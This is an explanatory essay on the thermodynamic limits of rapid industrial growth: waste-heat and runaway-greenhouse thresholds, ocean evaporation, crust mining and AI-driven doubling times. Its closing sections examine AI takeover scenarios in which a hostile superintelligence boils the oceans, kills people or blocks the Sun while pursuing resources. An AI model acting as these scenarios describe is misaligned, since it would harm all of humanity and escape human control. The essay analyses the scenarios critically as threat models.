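The lowest of these figures comes from a model that represents the atmosphere as a single column of air. Leconte and colleagues used a three-dimensional model, in which air sinks and dries out over the subtropics. Those dry regions let more heat escape and delay the runaway, although changes in the clouds partly offset this. Nobody knows exactly how clouds would behave in such a climate. A reasonable round figure for the threshold is 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, about a thousand times present energy use, but the true value could be half that.

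| Threshold | Added heat | Total | Multiple of present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious climate change (about 2 °C) | 2.7 W/m² | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ W | 70 |
| Possible collapse of biodiversity (6 °C) | About 7.5 W/m² | 4 × 10¹⁵ W | 200 |
| Human heat-stress limits over large areas (12 °C) | About 15 W/m² | 8 × 10¹⁵ W | 400 |
| Runaway greenhouse | 17–50 W/m² | 0.9–2.6 × 10¹⁶ W | 450–1,300 |
| Surface at 373 K, with no added water vapour | 430–850 W/m² | 2.2–4.3 × 10¹⁷ W | 12,000–23,000 |

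People in most places would die before the runaway began. In simulations by Leconte and colleagues of conditions just below the threshold, some land surfaces reach about 100 °C, while evaporation keeps the sea much cooler.

The last row of the table is misleading as a safety limit. Nachtrieb and Smith define a "Kelvin Limit" at which waste heat brings the surface to 373 K (100 °C). Their result corresponds to about 850 W/m², which matches a starting temperature of 255 K, the Earth's temperature without a greenhouse effect. Balbi and Lingam's equation, with today's greenhouse effect included, gives about 430 W/m², half as much. Both calculations leave out the water vapour that warming would add to the air. Once a runaway greenhouse effect had started, the surface would pass 373 K on its way to 1,400 K, so a tenth of the heat or less would be enough to reach 373 K.

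Some models also predict a "moist greenhouse", a hot but stable climate in which water reaches the upper atmosphere and slowly escapes to space. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) gives published surface-temperature thresholds of 332 to 350 K for this state. People could not live at those temperatures, but the water would take far longer to escape than any mining project considered here would last.

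### The claim that AI heat leaves 6.5 years

Waste heat today is far below all of these thresholds, but Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, warn that heat from human activity will breach critical ecological limits in less than 6.5 years and argue that artificial intelligence could shorten this to four or five years.

Zhu and Zhu say 0.3 °C of warming remains before the world is 1.5 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Warming the climate system by one degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so they calculate that the remaining warming would take 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 W/m² more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At that rate, it would absorb the required heat in 6.5 years.

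The arithmetic is right, but Zhu and Zhu describe the whole imbalance as "un-emitted waste heat". Most of it is heat from sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping fast enough. Heat from all human energy use equals about 3 per cent of the imbalance. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share of world electricity use at 1.5 per cent in 2024, which is roughly 50 gigawatts, or 0.0001 W/m², about one part in 14,000 of the imbalance. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main cause and that heat from AI is "currently a minor factor".

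Waste heat from AI would shorten the countdown to between four and five years only if, starting immediately, it averaged 11 to 23 times the heat that all human energy use releases now. AI powered by fossil fuels could speed up warming sooner, but through greenhouse gas emissions.

The estimate of 6.5 years to reach 1.5 °C is also uncertain. It implies warming of nearly 0.5 °C a decade, while the recent rate is about 0.3 °C. Some of the heat goes into the deep ocean, and a warmer planet radiates more. Greenhouse gases may well take the world past 1.5 °C in about that time anyway, with serious damage, but an irreversible collapse of the whole global ecosystem is a much stronger claim. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) repeats the countdown and also calls the imbalance waste heat.

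### Warming the oceans and boiling them away

Heating a kilogram of seawater from 4 °C to 100 °C takes about 0.4 megajoules (MJ), and evaporating it takes another 2.3 MJ. For the oceans' 1.4 × 10²¹ kg, the total is about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. Heating the steam to 1,400 K would nearly double the total.

*You May Fire When Ready*, by the Leicester physics students Hennessy, Manivannan and colleagues (2020), gives a much higher figure of 5.39 × 10²⁹ joules just to heat the oceans by 100 °C. But it uses a water mass of 1.4 × 10²⁴ kg, almost a quarter of the Earth's mass, possibly because the students mistook grams for kilograms. The ocean volume that Nachtrieb and Smith use confirms that the mass should be a thousand times smaller. The correct result is 5.4 × 10²⁶ joules, about a seventh of the energy needed to heat and evaporate the oceans.

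People would be in danger long before the oceans boiled, because the water near the surface warms first. The table compares the time needed to warm the top 100 metres of the oceans by 12 °C with the time needed to evaporate the oceans completely. The surplus is the heat the planet gains beyond what it radiates.

| Surplus heat | Top 100 m warms by 12 °C | Oceans evaporate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁶ W | 3 years | 5,900 years |
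| 10¹⁷ W | 7 months | 1,200 years |
| 10¹⁸ W | 3 weeks | 120 years |
| 10²⁰ W | 5 hours | 14 months |

The warming times assume that no heat mixes into deeper water. They would be about three times longer with the larger heat capacity that Zhu and Zhu use.

Some of the ocean would stay liquid until the surface reached 647 K (374 °C). Goldblatt and Watson point out that by 100 °C, water vapour would have doubled the air pressure, which raises the boiling point, so the oceans wouldn't suddenly boil at that temperature. The pressure would keep rising as more water evaporated. With all the water in the air, the vapour pressure would be 273 bar, according to Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet's *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (2023).

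A runaway just past the threshold might be very slow. In the main simulation by Chaverot and colleagues, the surplus never exceeded about 25 W/m² and settled at about 12 W/m², partly because thicker clouds reflected more sunlight. At those rates, the oceans would take roughly 9,000 to 19,000 years to evaporate. Stopping the runaway would still be hard. Cutting the simulated sunlight by 6 per cent after the surface had reached 369 K did not cool the planet. An industry that had triggered a runaway would probably have to shut down much of its activity to reverse it.

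### How fast a mine could work

The heat limits and the energy needed to process rock together set a maximum mining speed. At 10 MJ per kilogram, refining the top kilometre of land takes 4 × 10²⁷ joules, which happens to be almost the same as the energy needed to evaporate the oceans.

The times below assume that all the energy comes from nuclear fuel or from space and ends up as heat. Energy stored in the metal would shorten these times by up to about a fifth.

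| Limit on added heat | Top kilometre of land at 1 MJ/kg | Top kilometre of land at 10 MJ/kg | Whole crust at 10 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 W/m² | 25,000 years | 250,000 years | 17 million years |
| 15 W/m² (human heat-stress limits) | 1,700 years | 17,000 years | 1.2 million years |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ W (runaway greenhouse) | 630 years | 6,300 years | 440,000 years |

A mining industry could therefore grow very large without overheating the world. If it used 10 MJ per kilogram and released 1 W/m² of heat, averaged over the Earth's surface, it could process 1.6 trillion tonnes of rock a year, 15 times the mass of everything the world economy now extracts. At that rate, it still couldn't refine a large share of the top kilometre of crust within a few human lifetimes.

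Finishing that layer in a century would take 1.3 × 10¹⁸ watts, over 60 times the runaway threshold. Running at full power, the machines would warm the top 100 metres of the sea by 12 °C in about 16 days, after processing only 0.04 per cent of the rock. Most of the ocean would evaporate before the work was finished.

The gap is even larger for disassembly. If the machines lost 10 joules as heat for every 100 joules of lifting, quickly launching the first 3 × 10¹⁷ kg, about a twenty-millionth of the Earth's mass, would release enough heat to warm the top 100 metres of the sea by 12 °C. Launching one ten-thousandth of the planet would release enough waste heat to evaporate the oceans. Disassembly with the same machines would have to take about 40 million years to stay below the runaway threshold, or longer if the rock's own heat also escaped at the surface.

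### Damage that needs no global heating

Soil is seldom more than a few metres deep, so how quickly the land lost its soil would depend heavily on the order in which an industry mined it. If the industry dug each site to the full kilometre before moving on, the 250,000-year schedule would use up about 600 square kilometres of land a year. If it mined all the land in thin layers at the same overall rate, it would remove the top metre everywhere in 250 years.

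Removing the top kilometre of land without putting any rock back would also let the sea flood most of it, because land stands about 800 metres above sea level on average. The ground would later rise by about 800 metres, but that would take thousands of years.

Grinding rock makes dust, and about a billion tonnes of it, in particles two thousandths of a millimetre wide spread through the world's air, would block nearly two-thirds of direct sunlight, though much of the light would still reach the ground after scattering. That is one part in 400 million of the top kilometre. Rain usually clears dust from the lower air within a week or two, so the amount in the air would depend on how fast the rock was mined. On the century schedule, losing about 12 grams of fine dust per tonne of rock would keep a billion tonnes in the air. On the 250,000-year schedule, it would take about 30 kg per tonne, which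 miners could probably avoid even with poor dust control. Smaller amounts would still harm people nearby, because fine silica dust scars the lungs.

Some rock gives off gas when a plant heats or refines it. Limestone releases 44 per cent of its mass as carbon dioxide when it breaks down at around 900 °C. The air now contains about 425 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and Goldblatt and Watson cite an estimate that somewhat more than 10,000 would cause a moist greenhouse. Heating limestone equal to 0.04 per cent of the top kilometre would release about that much carbon dioxide, if the oceans absorbed none of it. A plant could avoid this by setting the limestone aside or capturing the gas.

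Oxygen could also become dangerous. Extracting all the iron and half the aluminium from a tonne of ordinary rock would release roughly 56 kg of oxygen. Atmospheric oxygen would double after miners had processed about 5 per cent of the layer. Air would then be about 35 per cent oxygen, and even damp vegetation would burn easily.

Digging into the mantle would expose hot rock. At 1,300 °C, 57,000 square kilometres of exposed rock, about the area of Croatia, would radiate 2 × 10¹⁶ watts. Once the rock had formed a solid skin a metre thick, it would take about 9 million square kilometres, nearly the area of the United States, to radiate as much. Magma also gives off sulphur dioxide. Iceland's Laki eruption of 1783 and 1784 produced about 15 cubic kilometres of lava and 120 million tonnes of the gas, and the famine that followed killed about a fifth of Iceland's population.

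Launching the rock through the atmosphere would also heat the air. Fast objects make air hot enough for nitrogen and oxygen to combine into nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone. Rockets would be impractical because they release so much heat. The Saturn V, which sent astronauts to the Moon, burned fuel containing nearly 800 MJ of energy for each kilogram it sent there, and most of that energy became heat. Launching the top kilometre with such rockets would take about 19 million years if heating were limited to 1 W/m². Electric launchers that released their loads above most of the air would do far less harm.

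### Ways to keep the surface habitable

Working slowly would solve the heat problem, but it would not preserve farmland or cities on the land being mined. It would also require every large operator to accept the same limit, because the heat from one mine warms the whole planet.

Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat than nuclear plants generating the same amount of electricity. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that making all land as dark as the ocean would add about 5 W/m², and panels are similarly dark. Nuclear plants generating as much electricity as panels across all land would release at least 2 × 10¹⁶ watts of heat, or 40 W/m², enough to risk a runaway greenhouse effect. The panels would still cause several degrees of warming, and they would cover the land people live on.

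Refining in space would reduce the heat released on Earth only if the launchers were efficient. Refining a kilogram of rock on the ground at 10 MJ releases about 8.5 MJ of waste heat. Launching that kilogram takes 63 MJ, so a launcher that lost more than about 13 joules as heat for every 100 joules spent on lifting would release more heat than the refinery it replaced. Similarly, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that a data centre in orbit has to run long enough to save the Earth more heat than its launch released. The finished metal would also have to stay in space, because each kilogram that came back would release about 63 MJ in the atmosphere unless a cable or similar device lowered it and recovered the energy.

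Shading the Earth would offset some waste heat. Goldblatt and Watson describe a proposal for millions of small sunshades between the Earth and the Sun, which would block 1.8 per cent of sunlight, or about 6 W/m². The Earth would have absorbed roughly 4 W/m² of that. The shades would last only decades, so someone would have to keep replacing them.

A much larger shade would take only a tiny share of the material needed for a swarm of solar collectors, but it would leave less light for plants. Even with no sunlight, the Earth could shed only about 240 W/m² of waste heat at its present temperature. At that rate, refining the top kilometre at 10 MJ per kilogram would still take about 1,000 years, and people would depend on the industry to survive in the dark.

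Sealed shelters could protect people for a time. Growing all their food under lamps would take roughly 10 to 20 kilowatts per person. For eight billion people, that is about six times the world's present energy use, but a small fraction of the power the mines would need. A shelter under 100 metres of rock would also stay cool for centuries if that rock were left unmined.

Cooling the shelters would be fairly easy at first. With the surface at 100 °C, removing a joule of heat from a room at 22 °C would take at least 0.26 joules of work. At 1,400 K, it would take at least 3.7 joules. By then, the steam outside would press on the walls as hard as seawater does 2.7 km down, so people would be safer in orbit.

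## How soon fast-growing AI industry could reach these limits

Human energy use would have to grow about a thousandfold to reach the threshold for a runaway greenhouse effect. That is about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Published estimates of the doubling time for an industry run by AI and staffed by robots range from days to years.

### Turning doublings into dates

Suppose an industry starts at today's 2 × 10¹³ watts, takes all its new power from nuclear fuel or from space, and releases it all as heat on the Earth. The heat thresholds depend on its power at a given moment, whereas mining and disassembly depend on the total energy it has used so far. For steady growth, once the industry is much larger than it was at the start, that total is

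total energy = present power × doubling time / 0.693

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Event | Doubling every month | Doubling every year | Doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat reaches 1 W/m² | 5 months | 5 years | 23 years |
| Power passes the runaway threshold (2 × 10¹⁶ W) | 10 months | 10 years | 50 years |
| Top 100 m of the sea is 12 °C warmer | 15 months | 11 years | 48 years |
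| Energy used could refine the top kilometre of land, or evaporate the oceans | 2 years | 22 years | 99 years |
| Energy used equals the Earth's binding energy | 3.5 years | 38 years | 180 years |
| Gap between the runaway threshold and the binding energy | 2.6 years | 28 years | 130 years |

The row for the sea assumes that no heat mixes below 100 metres and allows for the extra heat a warmer planet radiates. Water takes time to warm, so the sea's temperature lags behind industry's power use when growth is fast. The lag is small when growth is slow, so the sea reaches 12 °C slightly before the runaway threshold in the last column and after it in the others.

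Both of these events come before the mining is finished if the industry's power doubles at least once every 4,400 years. By the formula above, an industry with a 4,400-year doubling time would have used 4 × 10²⁷ joules, enough to refine the top kilometre, when its power reached 2 × 10¹⁶ watts. The doubling time would have to be longer than 270 million years for the industry to use the Earth's binding energy by then.

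The time between reaching the runaway threshold and reaching the binding energy depends on how fast energy use doubles. It is 28 doublings, or 28 years, if energy use doubles every year, and about 32 doublings, or 32 months, if it doubles every month. Faster growth requires slightly more doublings because less energy is used during each shorter doubling period.

The last two rows of the table ignore the limits on heat. If all the power became heat at the ground, the surface would pass 1,000 K after about 20 doublings, and few machines could keep working there. Dismantling the Earth would use most of the energy to lift material, so the industry could grow for longer. If its machines lost 10 joules as heat for every 100 joules of lifting, the surface would reach 1,000 K after about 24 doublings. Growth would then have to stop, and the rest of the job would take tens of thousands of years, unless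 the industry got rid of the heat in some other way.

An AI-run industry would start with only part of the world's energy supply. If it started at 50 gigawatts, roughly what AI used in 2024, it would need between eight and nine doublings just to match present human energy use.

### Estimates based on robots and factories

The most direct estimate of the doubling time comes from *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published it and calls it a "rough research note". It describes three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Next, robots run factories that build more robots and factories. In the last stage, extremely small machines build things from the atomic scale up.

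Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year or less at the start of the second stage, with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour to control it. It reaches this estimate in two ways.

The first estimate compares the value of factories with what they produce. American manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value. (The note gives both figures in billions, but only the ratio matters.) If all that output became new factories, manufacturing capital would double in about two years. Forethought thinks better management by AI could cut that time by a factor of two to four.

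The second is an estimate of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the speed of an average worker, would do work worth about $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that factories already exist, and building new ones quickly costs more, so Forethought raises the estimate to between one and two years. Forethought then halves that estimate because robot makers would no longer have to pay human engineers and managers.

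Both methods use prices, which can change a lot in an economy with no human workers, and both assume that robots can already do everything a skilled worker can. The most recent doubling in the number of robots in the world took six years.

Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. It estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. It puts the shortest possible doubling time at days or weeks, by analogy with animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

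If growth accelerated, all the dates in the table would be closer together. Suppose energy use grew in step with the number of robots, and the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings until it reached 11 days. Power would pass the runaway threshold after 5.4 years, and the total energy used would equal the Earth's binding energy after 6.7 years.

The last of those doublings could hardly be so fast, because collectors in space have to travel. In the yearly column of the table, the industry uses 5.5 × 10²⁴ watts by the end. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, collectors that are 30 per cent efficient would fill a disc 130 million km across to supply that power. Material moving at 10 km per second would take about 75 days to get from the centre to the edge. In the monthly column, the collectors would have to cover more than half of a sphere around the Sun, and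 material would take about a year to reach the far side at the same speed. Monthly doubling can't continue that far unless the industry builds collectors from material already nearby.

### An estimate based on energy payback

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people rarely make physical estimates of this kind. It says forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but not about how hard specific technologies would be to build. It wants researchers to choose one technology, state their assumptions about AI, and work out how long the job would take. It considers the fruit fly comparison weak evidence because an animal shows only that some physical things can double quickly.

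Epoch AI can think of only one public example of the kind of work it wants to see, Damon Binder's study of energy production after AI has automated human labour. Binder starts from payback time, which is how long an industry takes to produce enough output to replace everything that went into building it. The essential industry with the longest payback time limits how fast the whole economy can grow.

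The growth rates below are continuous, so a rate of 1 a year means the economy multiplies by about 2.7 each year. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate.

| Case | Highest growth rate, per year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's technology with robot labour | 1.15 | 7 months |
| The same economy, running on solar electricity | 0.48 | 17 months |
| Today's technology if energy were free | About 1.5 | 5.5 months |
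| Lightweight solar power system built in today's kind of factory | 7.8 | 32 days |
| Lightweight solar power system with purpose-built factories | 16 | 16 days |

The first three rows cover the whole economy and use American data from 2017 on what each industry buys from the others. They assume that robots and computers have replaced all human workers, that factories run around the clock, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Switching to solar power slows growth because today's panels and grids take about 1.6 years to produce output worth as much as what went into them, while steel mills take less than three weeks.

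Today's solar panels last for decades, but a fast-growing industry could use much shorter-lived ones. Binder's lightweight panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts a year. The full system, including iron batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 km long, would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. With the factories and the delays in building them included, the doubling time is about 16 days.

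That figure applies only to the power system. Robots and computer chips need longer supply chains and might limit economic growth more than energy does. The materials are also unproven. For example, the design requires the battery catalyst to last a full year, but it has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder used AI models to help design the system and size the factories, so the figures need independent checking.

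Solar power on the ground would also run out of land. Covering all land with these panels would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, 300 times present energy use. Reaching that output would take only eight doublings, or a little over four months at 16 days each. The panels use iodine and caesium, and known reserves of both would run short after two or three doublings, though seawater could supply iodine and other designs might avoid caesium.

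Those eight doublings would not cause a runaway greenhouse. To keep growing on the Earth after that, the industry would need nuclear power or energy beamed down from space, both of which add far more heat than solar panels on the ground.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejects the idea of such fast growth. In The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, he says that deploying robots takes much longer than people imagine, and points out that self-driving cars were "going to be everywhere by 2020". His experience is good evidence against expecting one-year doubling soon, but weaker evidence about what robots could do if they built and repaired one another without human help, since no industry has ever worked that way.

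### Extrapolating AI's electricity demand

Dates can also come from extending a present trend. Nachtrieb and Smith do this with the energy demand of AI, and calculate that growth of 15 per cent a year would bring the Earth's surface to 373 K, the boiling point of water, in 67 years. Their formula is

time = ln(final power / starting power) / growth rate

For 373 K the logarithm is about 10.0, and dividing it by 0.15 gives 67 years. At 1 per cent a year, the same warming would take 1,000 years.

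The calculation starts from the whole world's energy use, 633 exajoules a year, but Nachtrieb and Smith take the 15 per cent growth rate from a much smaller industry, data centres, only some of which run AI. Total energy use has grown by only 2.1 per cent a year since 1964, doubling about every 32 years.

If the calculation starts from AI's own consumption, the dates come about 40 years later. But most people would die long before the surface reached 373 K.

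| Event | All energy use grows at 15% | Only AI's energy use grows at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Heat stress makes large areas uninhabitable (8 × 10¹⁵ W) | 40 years | 80 years |
| Runaway greenhouse threshold (2 × 10¹⁶ W) | 46 years | 86 years |
| Surface at 373 K, by Nachtrieb and Smith's method | 67 years | 106 years |
| Energy used equals the Earth's binding energy | 165 years | 205 years |

Neither column is a forecast. A small industry can grow at 15 per cent a year by taking power from a grid that other customers paid for. Once it uses most of the world's electricity, it can grow at that rate only if the whole energy system does too. The calculation also extends a trend of about ten years for several decades.

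Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow the growth. Electricity could become too expensive, and chips and software could become more efficient. Companies could shift computing power from training AI models to running them, which takes less energy per task. Developers could also run short of new human-written training text, perhaps by 2032. The calculation leaves out these effects because it assumes a constant growth rate.

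They also ran a simulation in which AI's energy use grows at 15 per cent a year and all other energy use at 2 per cent. They expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, though those two rates would put the date nearer 2056. In the simulation, solar panels cover the land by about 2100, and fusion reactors use up the oceans' deuterium by about 2200. The 2200 date can't be right because the simulation leaves out climate change, and fusing one part in 4,000 of the deuterium would release enough heat to evaporate the oceans.

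If growth continues, a larger fuel supply delays these dates very little. At 15 per cent growth a year, ten times as much of any fuel lasts only about 15 years longer.

### Power plants that boil the oceans

Some writers describe what a hostile AI might do to the planet, and we can check their physical claims against the same figures. The best-known account is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. According to The Spectator, their story ends with tiny fusion generators that copy themselves every hour, until the oceans boil and the Earth is too hot for anything but machines. A review on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing describes the deaths as a side effect of the multiplying fusion plants rather than a planned attack.

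This scenario doesn't require removing rock from the Earth or mining on the scale of the crust. If making a kilogram of generator took 30 megajoules (MJ), the generator would need an output of over 8 kilowatts per kilogram to copy itself in an hour. At that output, machines supplying 10²⁰ watts would weigh about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ kg, or 0.003 per cent of the mass of the top kilometre of land. The oceans contain more than enough fuel. The fusion generator is the harder assumption. Nobody knows how to build a very small one, because a smaller volume of hot gas loses heat through its surface faster relative to the energy it produces.

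If such generators existed and doubled in number every hour, a single one-kilowatt generator would grow to the runaway threshold in about 44 hours. The generators would melt before they released enough energy to evaporate the oceans. Releasing that much would take 69 hours, and by then they would be producing 1.4 billion watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which would take a temperature of about 12,500 K to radiate.

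The growth would therefore have to slow hours before the oceans were gone. At a steady 10²⁰ watts, evaporating all the water would take about 14 months. Power plants could boil the oceans, but copying themselves every hour wouldn't let them do it in three days.

As the climate created by the machines warmed toward 1,400 K, the surface would become too hot even for ordinary electronics and steel. The Earth could remain too hot for people but cool enough for ordinary factories for years or centuries, depending on how much power the machines used. To keep operating there longer, the machines would have to remove the steam, block the Sun or reduce their own heat.

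Yudkowsky and Soares call the technologies they name speculative in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on their book's website. They are more confident that a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people, would build things that work close to the limits of physics. Those limits allow boiled oceans and machines that reproduce quickly, but they also restrict how fast a surface can shed heat.

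In an online discussion about the origin of the idea of boiling the oceans, one participant calculated that, ignoring the greenhouse effect, a thousand times present energy use would warm the Earth by 10 °C. The arithmetic is right, but with water vapour included, that much power is about enough to start a runaway greenhouse effect.

Another participant used a proposed figure of 10 kilowatts per kilogram for very small machines. At that power, 16 kg of machines for each of 10 billion people would release 1.6 × 10¹⁵ watts of heat. The participant suggested that this would melt the polar ice caps and that boiling the oceans would take about a hundred times more. Melting the ice would take nearly two centuries even if all the heat went into it, and a hundred times more power would take about 700 years to evaporate the oceans.

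The discussion also touched on whether ordinary nuclear plants could supply enough energy. One reply was that there is too little fission fuel. This is true of known uranium deposits and the uranium in seawater, but not of the uranium and thorium in the whole crust.

### How much time sparing the Earth would cost

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that if AI systems took control from people, there would be a 15 per cent chance that the resulting industrial growth would cause human extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative, and the estimate depends on guesses about the AI's goals as well as what its industry could do.

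Greenblatt lists boiling the oceans, using living things for energy or material, and disassembling the Earth as separate ways industry could kill people. Within about a decade, an industry that doubles every year could have enough power to boil the oceans, while disassembling the Earth would take several times longer even without a heat limit.

Living things are a poor source of energy. They contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of it would release around 2 × 10²² joules, less than the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a day and a half. An industry would have more reason to clear forests and farms for their land than for fuel.

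Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Whether an AI would accept even that delay depends on its goals.

A short delay is plausible if the industry can move into space. Suppose it limits its waste heat on the Earth to 1 W/m² and its launchers lose 10 joules as heat for every 100 joules of lifting. It could then launch about 2 × 10¹⁴ kg in a month. If this mass were made into solar film weighing 10 grams per square metre, it would generate nearly 9 × 10¹⁸ watts, about 50 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If it were made into collectors weighing 1 kg per square metre, it would generate half the power of that sunlight.

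Once those collectors were running, growth could continue in space without heating the Earth. The launchers would need about 300 times present human energy use, so the industry would already have to be very large. If it had good launchers by then, it would gain little by boiling the oceans. A participant in the online discussion similarly guessed that boiling the oceans would probably save only several days, and at most a few years.

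The delay would be longer if the launchers were inefficient, or if making chips and robots in space proved much harder than making panels. Greenblatt's estimate also applies to keeping people alive, possibly in shelters, and he expects that preserving the Earth's environment would require more.

One online objection to such scenarios is that people would fight back before the oceans boiled. They would either stop the AI early or lose, in which case the AI would kill them deliberately to remove the threat. On this view, billions of people are unlikely to die as a side effect of industry.

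The amount of warning depends on how quickly industry doubles. Waste heat of 1 W/m² would be easy to measure from space, and about five more doublings would bring it to the runaway threshold. That leaves about five months if industry doubles every month, five years if it doubles every year and 27 years if it doubles every five years. The machines themselves would be visible sooner, since industry would already use 25 times as much energy as people do now when its waste heat reached 1 W/m².

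### Blocking the sunlight

Moving industry into space would protect the Earth from its heat, but the solar collectors could eventually block the Earth's sunlight. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would use only a tiny share of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky nevertheless argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI that wanted as much energy as possible would have no reason to leave a gap in its collectors unless it cared about something on the Earth. He is replying to people who expect powerful AI to leave the planet alone because the solar system has so many other resources.

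This threat would come late, though it requires neither waste heat on the Earth nor disassembly. Capturing half the Sun's light at 30 per cent efficiency would supply 5.7 × 10²⁵ watts, a level the industry would reach after about 41 doublings. If it doubled every year, it would get there three years after it had used as much energy as disassembly needs.

Collectors near the Earth could darken it much sooner. A disc of collectors just large enough to shade the whole planet would generate about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, a level reached after only 11 doublings. The Spectator's summary of the book mentions a similar scenario in which crops fail as solar cells darken the sky.

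A shell of collectors inside the Earth's orbit wouldn't necessarily freeze the planet. The collectors would eventually give off most of the energy they captured as infrared radiation, so the Earth could receive about as much power as it does now. It might even get warmer, because clouds and ice reflect visible light much better than infrared. Plants would still die, because they can't use infrared for photosynthesis.

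Yudkowsky points out that people could live on very little of that energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. This figure includes only the energy in their food, not the much larger amount needed to grow it under lamps.
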